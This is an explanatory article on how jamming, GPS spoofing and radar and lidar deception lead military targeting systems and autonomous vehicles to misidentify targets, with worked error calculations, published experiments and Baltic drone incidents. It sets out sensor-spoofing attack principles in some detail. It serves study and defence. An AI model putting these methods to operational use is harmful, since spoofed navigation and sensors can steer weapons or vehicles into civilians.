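# Sensor spoofing, lost communications and target misidentification in military AI

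## How does an automated system decide what it is looking at?

Automatic target recognition is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "tank" or "truck". Armed forces run it on drones and missiles, and in command systems that pool reports from many sensors. It is the middle part of the kill chain, the sequence that begins when a sensor picks up light, heat or radio energy and ends with a decision to use force. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington research institute CSIS, describes target recognition as routine in Ukraine. It also reports that the Pentagon made its own targeting software, the Maven Smart System, a formal program of record in March 2026.

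Much of the demand for automation comes from electronic warfare, the fight over radio signals. Most drones need a continuous link to a human pilot, and when an enemy cuts it they crash or drift off course. Onboard software can take over some of the pilot's work, but it then has to do that work where an enemy is trying to blind and deceive it. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, points out that designers did not build the learning methods behind such software to compete with an intelligent opponent.

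### From sensor to engagement

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a heavy vehicle parked under trees beside a country road, in a district where an enemy unit keeps mobile missile launchers. Much has to go right before anyone can identify the vehicle as a launcher, and more before anyone can properly fire at it.

The drone's camera turns light into a grid of numbers, and a radar does much the same with echoes. Every later step works on those numbers, so the whole chain depends on the sensor's output coming from the scene in front of it. Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. Spoofing feeds a receiver or sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. Spoofing is often worse for targeting, because jamming usually leaves a gap that the system can register, whereas good spoofing leaves data that look ordinary.

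In the detection step, the software searches the image for patches that stand out from the background and draws a box around each one. Its designers set a threshold for how much a patch must stand out. With a low threshold the software also marks many rocks and sheds, and with a high one it misses vehicles under trees. Either way, the designers assume that the terrain being searched resembles the backgrounds in the training images.

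Classification gives each box a name. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in *Without GPS and constant communication*, a 2026 survey of specialists by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, that the computer compares the camera image with preloaded examples and adjusts the engine or control surfaces to steer at the match. Many modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, then score every class on a list and choose the one with the highest score. The list is usually closed, so if it holds "tank", "truck" and "launcher" but not "crane lorry", a crane lorry will still be classified as one of the three. It sometimes gets a high score, because the score reflects resemblance to the training examples and is not by itself a probability of being right.

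Designers can let a system abstain, meaning that it does not classify or engage when its confidence is too low. This helps only when confidence falls, and an opponent can keep it high with decoys or adversarial patterns. A decoy is a dummy object meant to be mistaken for a real target. An adversarial pattern is a marking or shape computed to make a particular kind of classifier err.

The system follows a moving vehicle by keeping a track, a running record of one object's position, motion and identity. It must decide which existing track each new observation belongs to, a step called track association. Suppose two lorries, one labelled "launcher", pass under a bridge together. When they come out, the software matches them to their tracks by predicted position and appearance, and it can swap them, leaving the label on the wrong lorry. Tracking also needs fresh data, because a lorry at 36 km/h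 moves ten metres during each second of latency, the delay between an observation and its use. This delay is usually seconds or minutes.

Geolocation turns a spot in an image into coordinates on the ground. The computer calculates an object's position from the drone's own position, the direction the camera points and the distance to the object. Any error in the drone's position shifts the result by the same amount. The effect of an error in direction grows with distance, so one degree at three kilometres puts the point about 52 metres off. The drone's own position comes from satellite navigation or, when that fails, from inertial navigation, which uses onboard accelerometers and gyroscopes and becomes less accurate over time. Some systems also compare the terrain below with a stored map. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, told UNN that her company does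 this for the final correction before a strike. This is a sensible answer to jamming, though the system then relies on an up-to-date map instead of a radio signal.

Once the coordinates are known, the system or its operators can check stored records of what stands at that place, who uses it, and whether anyone has ruled out an attack on it. US forces keep no-strike lists of places such as hospitals and schools. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) set out policy for these lists and a method for estimating, before an attack, the harm to whatever surrounds the target. Their later *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) has separate headings for identifying a protected entity, verifying it, approving and distributing the list, and handling a change of status. Any part of this clerical work can lag behind events and leave outdated data, meaning a stored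 record that was once right but no longer matches the site or object.

Errors in the coordinates also carry over to the database lookup. If the coordinates are off by one compound, the database returns a correct entry for the wrong building or no entry at all, and a hurried operator may take a missing entry as permission to strike.

Sensor fusion, which combines several sensors into one estimate, provides a partial check on these problems. The Pentagon apparently wants to extend the idea to whole platforms. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the US military revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not released it. Under that doctrine, AI would compare data from several platforms to corroborate what they collected. Several targeting experts also hope for automatic checks against public maps, with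 a human reviewing any anomaly. Such checks are only as useful as their sources are independent. If two drones take their position from the same spoofed signal, their data will match even though both are wrong.

The decision to engage depends on positive identification, the standard of certainty that a force requires before it treats something as a lawful target. Even close allies differ over how to treat any remaining doubt. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, contains a presumption that a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation against it, arguing that it might demand more certainty than combat allows.

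To help identify a craft, an automated system can use IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system in which friendly craft identify themselves by replying to a query. A correct reply is good evidence that a craft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly craft may have a broken set, a wrong code or a jammed channel, and a civilian craft may not carry the equipment.

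If a person decides remotely, the chain also needs a working communications link. Engineers prepare for its loss in two ways. Target lock is onboard software that keeps following an object a human has marked, even if the link drops. Lost-link behaviour is what an uncrewed system is programmed to do when it loses contact with its operator, such as returning home.

### Wrong class, wrong object, wrong record

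The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and degraded communications among the causes of failure but does not define them. The list also does not distinguish between the kinds of mistake that result. Misidentification occurs when a force or its software treats the wrong object, person or place as the target, which can happen in at least three different ways.

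Misclassification occurs when the software gives an object the wrong class, such as labelling a timber lorry under the trees a "launcher". Alhajjar gives the example of an autonomous weapon that mistakes friendly combat vehicles for enemy ones, and the opposite case of an enemy fighter jet classified as a bird. Better training images or a better camera may well reduce these errors.

A system can classify an object correctly and still select the wrong one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered to find cover. The drones find tanks, but nobody can say whether they belong to the formation that the commander approved. A classifier cannot determine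 this because it identifies only an object's type, while membership in a formation depends on the individual tank's history. Only an unbroken track, or a fresh look by someone who knows what the commander approved, can establish that a tank is one of the intended targets.

A system can also identify the right object but have the wrong record for it. For example, the coordinates may be exact and the camera may show the building in the file, but the file describes a headquarters that moved out last year. This error is perhaps the hardest to catch from inside the system, because every sensor has worked and the usual checks compare the object with the record, without testing whether the record is accurate. On a narrow reading, such a strike would also fall outside the Department of Defense's definition of an unintended engagement, which covers force against persons or objects that commanders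 or operators did not intend to target. The commander did intend to strike that building, but was mistaken about what it was. The strike would still count if the harm to the people inside were considered unacceptable collateral damage, which the definition also covers.

### Who selects the target

How far such an error carries through the targeting process depends on where a human is involved. Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by the operator's role rather than by how sophisticated their software is. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended, once activated, to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator selected, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further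 intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable.

People in the field often describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". Terekh told UNN that a person in the loop takes part directly in the critical decision, while an operator on the loop watches the system carry out stages of the task by itself and can intervene.

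Each category depends on conditions that interference can remove. Supervision requires a working link and an operator with time to react. "Fire and forget" munitions, which home in on a target after launch without further guidance, count as semi-autonomous as long as the unit's procedures maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's field when it switches on. Those procedures depend on predicting where objects will be at that moment, and latency or a false position can make the prediction wrong without any change to the weapon or its category.

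The Pentagon's definition of a specific target group covers a particular formation of tanks but excludes general classes of targets, even a particular model of tank. Classifiers are good at identifying a tank's model, but under this definition the model is not enough to show that the operator selected that tank. Tan argues that the Pentagon has left unclear how tightly bound a group must be, and that a swarm hunting a formation's scattered tanks one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

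These are American definitions, and international forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The American definitions may also change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and no replacement seems to have been published by early October. Bondar and Mande want the new text to cover the software that assigns targets across a network as well as the munition itself.

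In practice, humans still make most targeting decisions. According to the CSIS analysis, a typical strike by one first-person-view drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. The analysis is less consistent about full autonomy. It states in one place that nobody has fielded it end to end on a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

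### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a good classifier can mislead the person who reads its alerts, because targets are usually rare. Suppose a district holds 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them missile launchers. The software flags 90% of the launchers (its hit rate) and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles (its false-alarm rate). Now suppose interference lowers the hit rate to 60% and raises the false-alarm rate to 10%. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

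| | Clear conditions | Under interference |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged, of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Other vehicles flagged, of 990 | 49.5 | 99 |
| Total alerts | 58.5 | 105 |
| Share of alerts that are right | about 15% | about 6% |

The last row is the number of launchers flagged divided by all alerts, or 9 / 58.5 in clear conditions and 6 / 105 under interference. An alert is therefore right about one time in seven in clear conditions and about one time in eighteen under interference. An operator who hears that the software "catches 90% of launchers" may wrongly assume that an alert is 90% likely to be right. Interference also nearly doubles the number of alerts, so the operator has less time to check each one even though each is less likely to be right.

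Most of the software's alerts in the original district are wrong mainly because launchers are rare there. If the same software were used in clear conditions at a depot where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, about 95% of its alerts would be right (450 of 475). To make even half the alerts right in the original district, with the hit rate still at 90%, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

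The other remedy is to check every flagged vehicle with a second sensor. If that sensor has the same clear-weather rates and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it confirms 8.1 of the 9 launchers and only about 2.5 of the 49.5 other vehicles. Roughly 77% of the confirmed alerts are then right. If one decoy design fools both sensors in the same way, the second sensor repeats the first one's mistakes and the figure stays at about 15%.

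## How does losing or falsifying GPS lead to the wrong target?

A drone or missile usually gets its position from GPS, the American satellite navigation system, or from a similar system such as Europe's Galileo. Jamming deprives it of that position, and spoofing gives it a false one. The drone or missile uses its position to locate nearly everything else, so an error in that position also affects the area it searches, the coordinates it computes and the records it looks up.

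### Why GPS is easy to drown and possible to imitate

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the travel times of satellite signals. Each satellite broadcasts a coded signal that carries the time it was sent, and the receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. With four satellites, it can solve for its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so changes that small in arrival times can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

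GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and their signals reach the ground weaker than the electrical noise inside the receiver. The receiver can find them only because it has a copy of the code and searches the noise for that pattern. Radio power falls with the square of the distance. A transmitter 20 km away is a thousand times closer than a satellite, so each watt it sends towards the receiver arrives about a million times stronger. As a result, a fairly low-power jammer can block GPS over a wide area.

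Civil GPS is unencrypted and carries no authentication, as Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* explains, so a receiver has no built-in way to check who sent a signal. If a spoofer transmits a stronger imitation of the GPS signal, the receiver may lock on to it and compute whatever position the imitation implies. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) judged a precise spoofer to be orders of magnitude harder to build than a jammer, but added that much cruder equipment could still confuse a commercial drone.

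A sudden false jump is fairly easy to notice. If the reported position moves 500 metres in one second while the accelerometers measure no matching acceleration, the navigation software can reject the reading. A slow false drift looks much more like ordinary sensor error or a crosswind. Each small step also shifts the software's own position estimate, so the software judges the next false reading against a reference that has already moved.

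### How far a drone drifts without GPS

A drone that loses GPS falls back on inertial navigation. Its computer adds up acceleration to get speed, then adds up speed to get distance. A constant accelerometer error, called a bias, therefore grows with the square of time:

error ≈ ½·b·t²

Here *b* is the bias and *t* is the time since the last good position. A bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, gives an error of 18 metres after 60 seconds and 450 metres after 300 seconds.

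Gyroscope error adds to the position error. The computer uses the gyroscopes to track which way is down, so that it can subtract gravity from the accelerometer readings. If its estimate of down is off by one milliradian (about 0.06 degrees), roughly 0.01 m/s² of gravity is counted as horizontal acceleration, the same error as the bias in the example. A gyroscope that drifts steadily makes this tilt grow, and the resulting position error grows with the cube of time. At a drift of 10 degrees an hour, the position error is about 17 metres after 60 seconds and more than two kilometres after 300.

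Better instruments drift far more slowly, but their price is hard to justify on a drone that flies only once. The simple formulas no longer hold over an hour-long flight, though the error with cheaper sensors would still be kilometres. A long-range drone therefore needs some outside correction during the flight.

### From the drone's position to the target's

The target's coordinates inherit this error. A common estimate of target location error is:

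√(σ_p² + (R·σ_θ)²)

In this formula, σ_p is the typical error in the drone's position, *R* is the distance to the target and σ_θ is the typical pointing error of the camera, in radians. The formula leaves out smaller errors, such as those in the measured distance. At a range of 3,000 metres with a pointing error of 5 milliradians, the pointing term is 15 metres. Good GPS adds only a few metres of position error, so the total stays at about 15 metres. If the position error grows to 100 metres, the total rises to about 101 metres, and even a perfect camera mount would barely reduce it.

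The formula works only if the software has a realistic value for σ_p. Under jamming, the software can track how long it has been without a position and raise σ_p accordingly. A spoofed receiver reports an error of only a few metres, so the software still computes a target location error of 15 metres when the true error may be 100. Averaging many pictures does not help, because the false position shifts every object in the same direction by the same amount.

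### How a wrong place becomes a wrong identity

After such a shift, a system can strike the wrong object without misclassifying anything. Suppose a commander approves a search for a missile launcher within 500 metres of a road junction, and the drone arrives 450 metres off course after five minutes without GPS. It still searches a circle with a 500-metre radius, but about 55% of that circle lies outside the approved area. If the launcher is at the junction and the drift exceeds 500 metres, the launcher is outside the circle. The software still scores the heavy vehicles it finds there, and any it selects will be the wrong target.

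A specialist interviewed by UNN warned that a drone sent 200 km on its own could pick up an error on the way and end up threatening friendly forces or civilians. The same article also makes the more optimistic claim that electronic warfare cannot, "in a certain sense", confuse a drone with AI on board. That may be true of the last few hundred metres, when the drone steers by camera, but the camera can only search the area that earlier navigation has brought the drone to.

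To avoid retrieving the wrong entry from a no-strike list, careful software would check every entry within the likely error of the target's coordinates. The area to check grows with the square of that error, so going from 15 to 101 metres makes it about 45 times larger. In a town, the operator might then have to rule out dozens of protected buildings before a strike. Spoofing shifts the coordinates without raising the estimated error, so the software searches a small circle around the wrong point.

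Position errors can mix up tracks as well. Two lorries might be driving 60 metres apart, with one drone correctly tracking the front lorry as the launcher. A second drone, whose estimate of its own position is off by 60 metres along the road, sees the rear lorry but reports it at the front lorry's location. Software that matches reports by position will add this sighting to the launcher's track. If the second drone then takes over the pursuit, it will follow the rear lorry, now labelled as the launcher.

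GPS also supplies the time, and many systems use it to keep their clocks in step. Without it, an ordinary quartz clock that is off by one part in a million gains or loses 3.6 milliseconds in an hour. This hardly matters for following vehicles, since a lorry at 72 km/h moves only seven centimetres in 3.6 milliseconds. But it matters a great deal for a system that locates an enemy radio by comparing when its signal reaches several receivers, because a disagreement of one microsecond between the receivers' clocks corresponds to 300 metres of signal travel. A spoofer can also falsify the time. If two drones' clocks then differ by two seconds, their reports place the same lorry at positions 40 metres apart, and the software may record two lorries or match one report to a neighbouring vehicle.

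### Experiments on navigation

The best-known test of drone spoofing took place on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Shepard and colleagues from the University of Texas carried it out at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. Their target was an unmodified Hornet Mini, a small helicopter drone of a kind that police used. It combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors. The drone hovered about 18 metres above the ground while the team transmitted false GPS signals from a hilltop 620 metres away.

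The false signals made the drone's software register a movement that had not happened. The autopilot corrected for it by flying the opposite way, and a safety pilot stood by to stop the drone from drifting out of control. The team briefly controlled the drone in all three dimensions. The drone did not use GPS for its height, but it did for its vertical speed, so a false reading of a climb was enough to send it towards the ground.

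Two years later, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) gave the theory behind such tests in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*. They count a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate its estimates of its own position and speed. They conclude that a captured drone might fly far from its planned route without raising an alarm.

According to Shepard and colleagues, a drone captured in this sense is not difficult to crash, but it is difficult to steer precisely. The spoofer's operator has to know the drone's true position to within metres in real time and estimate where its autopilot is trying to go. This is much easier with one's own drone hovering at a test range than with an enemy drone arriving at night.

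Designers often hope that sensor fusion will defeat spoofing, because a false GPS signal then has to compete with other sensors. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested this on software from Apollo, the self-driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. The software combines GPS and inertial sensors with lidar, a laser scanner whose scans it matches to a stored map. It does this with a Kalman filter, the standard method for combining navigation sensors. The filter predicts the vehicle's position, compares the prediction with each new measurement and moves a fraction *K* of the way towards the measurement. In the simplest case:

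K = P / (P + R)

*P* is the variance (the squared typical error) of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the measurement. If the typical errors are 0.1 metres for the prediction and 0.3 metres for GPS, *K* is 0.1, so a false GPS reading moves the estimate a tenth of the way from the prediction to the reading. If the prediction's error rises to 0.3 metres, *K* becomes 0.5 and the same false reading has five times the effect.

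Shen and colleagues first searched for the false GPS readings that would most distort a car's estimated position in ten-second windows of a recorded four-minute drive in California. In 76% of the windows, lidar corrections kept even the most harmful readings from moving the estimate 0.9 metres sideways, the distance needed to take a car off a local road. In 14%, however, the deviation grew exponentially and passed two metres. The filter that combines GPS and lidar was already highly uncertain in these windows, so it gave GPS more weight. The estimate then moved so far that the filter began to reject the correct lidar readings as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

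They then built an attack that exploits such moments and ran it against six recorded drives. With up to two minutes to work and the best settings for each recording, it pushed the position estimate off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. When the team had to choose the settings beforehand, the average success rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. These results come from recorded data and assume an attacker who follows the car and tracks its position throughout. A second position sensor protects the estimate only while the filter gives it enough weight, and the same is probably true of drones, since many use the same kind of filter.

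More recent research is on neural networks that steer the drone themselves. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025) studied a network that learned to fly by trial and error in a simulator. The network receives a depth image of the view ahead and the distance and direction to the destination, then outputs a speed and a turn. A false GPS position changes that distance and direction, so it can alter the steering even when the depth image clearly shows an obstacle.

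In one simulation, a slow false drift shifted the position estimate of PX4, a widely used autopilot, without triggering its check for bad readings. In a separate simulation, the team applied a drift it considered realistic to the network's position input, and the drone flew into an obstacle it otherwise avoided. The team never ran the two parts together, and the paper's figures for the drift differ by a factor of ten, so the paper is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how easily an enemy could exploit it.

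A false GPS signal sent to one drone in a swarm can make other drones crash. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated swarms in which each drone broadcasts its position and steers by its neighbours' positions. They gave one drone a GPS position that was off by 5 or 10 metres, which many defences for single drones ignore because normal GPS error can be as large. Its neighbours moved to keep the formation and hit an obstacle or each other. The team ran 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and position error, using two common control methods, and searched each mission for a case that led to a collision.

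| Control method and false distance | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek, 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber, 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber, 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of missions in which the search found at least one harmful case, not the odds that a single attempt would work. The simulations also left out wind and other disturbances. Even so, they point to a problem that encrypted messages would not solve, because the misled drone itself sends the same wrong position to all its neighbours. A swarm that pools sightings of targets could spread an error in the same way, although the team measured only collisions and lost progress.

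In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) survey 121 papers on attacks against autonomous vehicles. They argue that a sensor error matters only if it persists through sensor fusion and every later step and changes what the vehicle does. The Texas test showed such a change in a real aircraft, while the other three experiments showed it only in software. None of the four included a weapon or an object to identify, so the evidence for the last step, from changed behavior to a wrong target, comes from geometry and events in the field.

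### Drones that came down in the wrong country

Much of that field evidence comes from Ukraine's long-range strikes on Russia. In March 2026 Ukraine attacked Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea, and within about 48 hours its drones came down in all three Baltic states. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that one struck the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia at 3:43 a.m. on 25 March. The station is less than 50 km from Ust-Luga, a port Ukraine was attacking that night. Nobody was hurt and the station kept running, but the commander of Estonia's forces said with fairly high confidence that the drone had carried explosives. It is unclear whether the drone steered for the chimney or flew into it by chance.

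On 19 May a Romanian fighter jet on a NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia. Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, said it was "most likely" a Ukrainian drone diverted by jamming, according to WTOP's *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone* (2026). In November at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace in one night, Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported for Reuters in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*.

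Pevkur's successor, Martin Herem, later said that 39 drones had entered Estonia on 12 days in 2026 and that six had come down there (ERR News, *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026*, 2026). He compared this with the thousands of drones that had attacked Russian targets near Estonia in the same period. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, under 2% of them are known to have entered Estonia. The true share that went astray must be higher, because Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and the count excludes drones that strayed over Russia, the sea or other countries.

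Officials disagree on how much of this to blame on electronic warfare. Kyiv says Russian jamming steered some of its drones off course, according to Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat*. Herem was more cautious, listing human or technical errors in the drones' settings as possible causes, along with electronic or physical Russian air defence. He also said nobody could give a substantiated explanation for one drone that reached Estonia in November after crossing Lithuania and Latvia. Some targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukraine, and Military Times points out that flights this long magnify small navigational errors even without interference.

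UNIAN's *Росія тероризує НАТО українськими дронами*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Times, presents the stronger claim that Russia steers the drones into NATO countries on purpose. Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former senior official at Latvia's defence ministry, argues that Russia may have found diverted drones a cheap way to test NATO's defences and create political trouble. One incident in May led Latvia's defence minister to resign and contributed to the fall of its government.

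A motive is only weak evidence of intent, and jamming and spoofing to protect the ports would also send drones astray. The Texas test suggests that steering a particular drone to a chosen building would be very difficult. Pushing many drones roughly westwards would require much less precision, so the technical evidence does not rule out a deliberate policy. Whether the diversion is deliberate matters less for targeting, because an explosive drone can reach the wrong place either way.

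### Which remedies help

Encrypted military GPS is the most direct defense against forged signals. An enemy without the key cannot generate a valid signal, although in principle it can record a real one and retransmit it with a delay. Encryption does not stop jamming, and it helps only if the receiver keeps using the encrypted signal. After Iran captured an American surveillance drone in 2011, an Iranian engineer claimed that spoofing had brought it down. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims highly questionable, but they mention other experts' conjecture that the attack could have worked if Iran jammed the military signal and the drone's software then fell back on civil GPS. Military receivers also need a secure supply of keys, which is difficult to provide for cheap drones that often crash in enemy territory.

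Shepard and colleagues recommended adding a digital signature to civil GPS signals. Galileo has since introduced one on its open service. A signature makes satellite data harder to forge but, like encryption, does not prevent jamming.

Directional antennas help against jamming. An array of several small antennas can combine their outputs to sharply reduce reception from the direction of a jammer while still receiving most satellites. In theory, an array with *N* elements can block *N* − 1 sources, so four elements can deal with three jammers. The array can also reveal some spoofing, because real satellite signals arrive from many parts of the sky, while those from a single spoofer all arrive from one direction. But extra jammers can overwhelm the array, and it adds weight and cost.

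Image-based navigation doesn't use satellite signals. The drone photographs the ground, and its computer compares the picture with a stored aerial or satellite image at many possible positions. The best match becomes the new position estimate and removes the accumulated inertial drift. Fire Point, whose drones use this method, told UNN that it was still mainly gathering more accurate data for its inertial systems. If planners pick the target from the same image, an error in the image's coordinates largely cancels out, because it affects both the drone's estimated position and the target's.

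A related method, terrain-based navigation, measures the height of the ground along the flight path and looks for the same profile on an elevation map. It works in darkness and through cloud, but it needs hills, because the flat profile of a plain or a lake matches many places on the map.

Camera matching has a similar weakness. Snow can hide the roads and field edges used for matching, and open water or uniform steppe has few such features. Many positions then match about equally well, so the best match may be best only by chance. Repeated patterns, such as rows of identical houses, can be worse because they may produce a strong match in the wrong place. Shelling, floods and tree felling change the ground, so an accurate current image no longer resembles the stored one.

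Long gaps between corrections make it harder to find the right match. With the accelerometer bias above, the drone's position error grows 25-fold between 60 and 300 seconds without a correction, so the computer has to search 625 times the area for a match, and that area contains many more lookalikes. If the software responds to a poor match by giving more weight to GPS, it recreates the condition in which Shen and colleagues found spoofing most effective. Designers can have the drone ignore GPS whenever they expect spoofing, but it then relies on inertial navigation until it reaches ground that the camera can recognise.

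## Can a sensor be made to report something that is not there?

A spoofed GPS signal makes a drone miscalculate its own position. An enemy can also interfere with the sensors that observe the target, so that the data are wrong before any software classifies them. The interference can remove a real object from the data, add one that does not exist, or make a real one appear in the wrong place.

These errors affect targeting in different ways. If the sensor data omits a launcher, software that ranks candidates will put the next best match first, and that may be a lorry. If the data omits an ambulance beside the launcher, the estimate of harm to bystanders will be too low. A false aircraft can lead a defender to fire an interceptor missile into empty sky, and a false launcher can draw fire onto whoever is at that spot. Changing an object's reported position has much the same effect as the coordinate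 errors that GPS spoofing causes.

### Radar

A radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo:

distance = c·t / 2

A radar calculates the distance to an object as *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. An echo that arrives after 100 microseconds comes from an object 15 km away. This distance is right only if the received signal is an echo of that pulse, and a radar cannot easily tell an echo from a good copy of one.

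A deception jammer records a radar's pulse and replays it after a short delay. Each extra microsecond of delay puts the false target 150 metres farther away, and replaying the pulse at several delays produces several false targets. An aircraft's jammer can also shift the aircraft's apparent position. It first sends a copy that overlaps the aircraft's own echo but is stronger, so the radar's tracking software follows the copy. The jammer then lengthens the delay, and the track drifts away from the aircraft. When the jammer stops transmitting, the software finds nothing at the tracked position.

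A jammer cannot copy a pulse before receiving it, so simple replay can only create false targets beyond the jammer. To create one closer to the radar, the jammer has to predict the next pulse, and many military radars vary their pulses to make that harder. The jammer's advantage in signal strength also shrinks as it approaches the radar. An echo travels out and back, so its strength falls with the fourth power of distance, while the jammer's signal travels one way and falls with the square. When the distance halves, the echo becomes 16 times stronger and the false signal only four times stronger.

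Armed forces have deceived radar since the Second World War, when bombers dropped strips of foil to produce false echoes. Combat aircraft have carried record-and-replay jammers for decades, though how well current jammers work against current radars is mostly secret. An automated air defence system may waste missiles on false targets, and it may also endanger an airliner. If a false track labelled hostile passes close to the airliner, the software can assign the airliner's next echo to that track and then treat the airliner as hostile.

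Published success rates come mostly from car radars, which send continuous signals of rising frequency instead of separate pulses. These radars also measure an object's speed, so their software could reject a false object if its speed does not match its change in distance. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (Komissarov, 2021) showed that a single rogue radar can falsify speed and distance so that they match. The victim radar registered a phantom emergency stop in one scenario and a phantom acceleration in the other.

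Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*, attacked a car radar without knowing its settings in advance. They used a software-defined radio, a general-purpose computer-controlled transmitter and receiver, which determined the settings after observing six of the radar's measurement cycles. In their evaluation, 90% of the false objects appeared within 1.09 metres of the intended distance and 0.12 metres per second of the intended speed. They report that more than 95% of attacks succeeded, based on simulations and physical tests combined.

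Hunt and colleagues also made real objects disappear from a radar's output by exploiting the way it filters out noise. The software calculates a threshold from the average noise nearby and marks an object only if its echo exceeds that threshold. Suppose the threshold is ten times the noise. With noise of 1 unit, an echo of 30 units exceeds the threshold of 10. If an attacker raises the surrounding noise to 4 units, the threshold rises to 40 and the software ignores the same echo. If the attacker adds a false object elsewhere at the same time, the real one seems to move.

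Many military radars set their thresholds in a similar way, so this weakness is not limited to cars. The success rates are much less likely to apply to military radars, which may send far more power through a narrower beam and may vary their signals in ways that six cycles would not reveal. The team did succeed against car radars with basic randomisation, but it attacked only the radar, not the other sensors that most cars carry.

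An enemy can sometimes change what a radar detects without a transmitter, by using reflective surfaces or absorbing materials. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks on radio sensing, covers both methods.

### Lidar

Lidar times laser pulses in the same way and turns the returns into a three-dimensional cloud of points. A delay of one nanosecond shifts a point by 15 centimetres. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) explains that an attacker's laser light reaches the sensor through the same channel as real reflections, so the sensor registers it as genuine.

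Making a lidar report an object that isn't there takes precise timing. As with radar, replaying a pulse can only add distance. To make points appear nearer, the attacker has to predict where the lidar is in its scan, and many newer lidars randomise their timing to prevent this. Removing a real object takes less precision. The attacker sends a rapid stream of stronger pulses, which drown out the real returns and leave randomly scattered points in their place.

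Until recently, researchers had tested such attacks only at distances of up to 15 metres and mostly on stationary sensors. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested them on a straight private road. They placed a laser device two metres from the lane, with a pedestrian ten metres from the device. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards them at up to 60 km/h, while the device tracked the lidar automatically from about 110 metres away.

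The team tested two lidars with different detection software. One lidar checks returning pulses for a timing pattern to distinguish its own light from that of other lidars. The table gives the results at 60 km/h and how often the software detected the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance from car to pedestrian | Lidar without pulse check: attack success | Same lidar: detection without attack | Lidar with pulse check: attack success | Same lidar: detection without attack |
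|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

The result is convincing for the lidar without a pulse check. The attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was 20 metres away, the distance it needs to stop at that speed even if it brakes at once. The figures for the other lidar are harder to interpret because its software missed the pedestrian about half the time at 20 to 30 metres even without the attack. A success rate of 50% therefore shows no clear effect.

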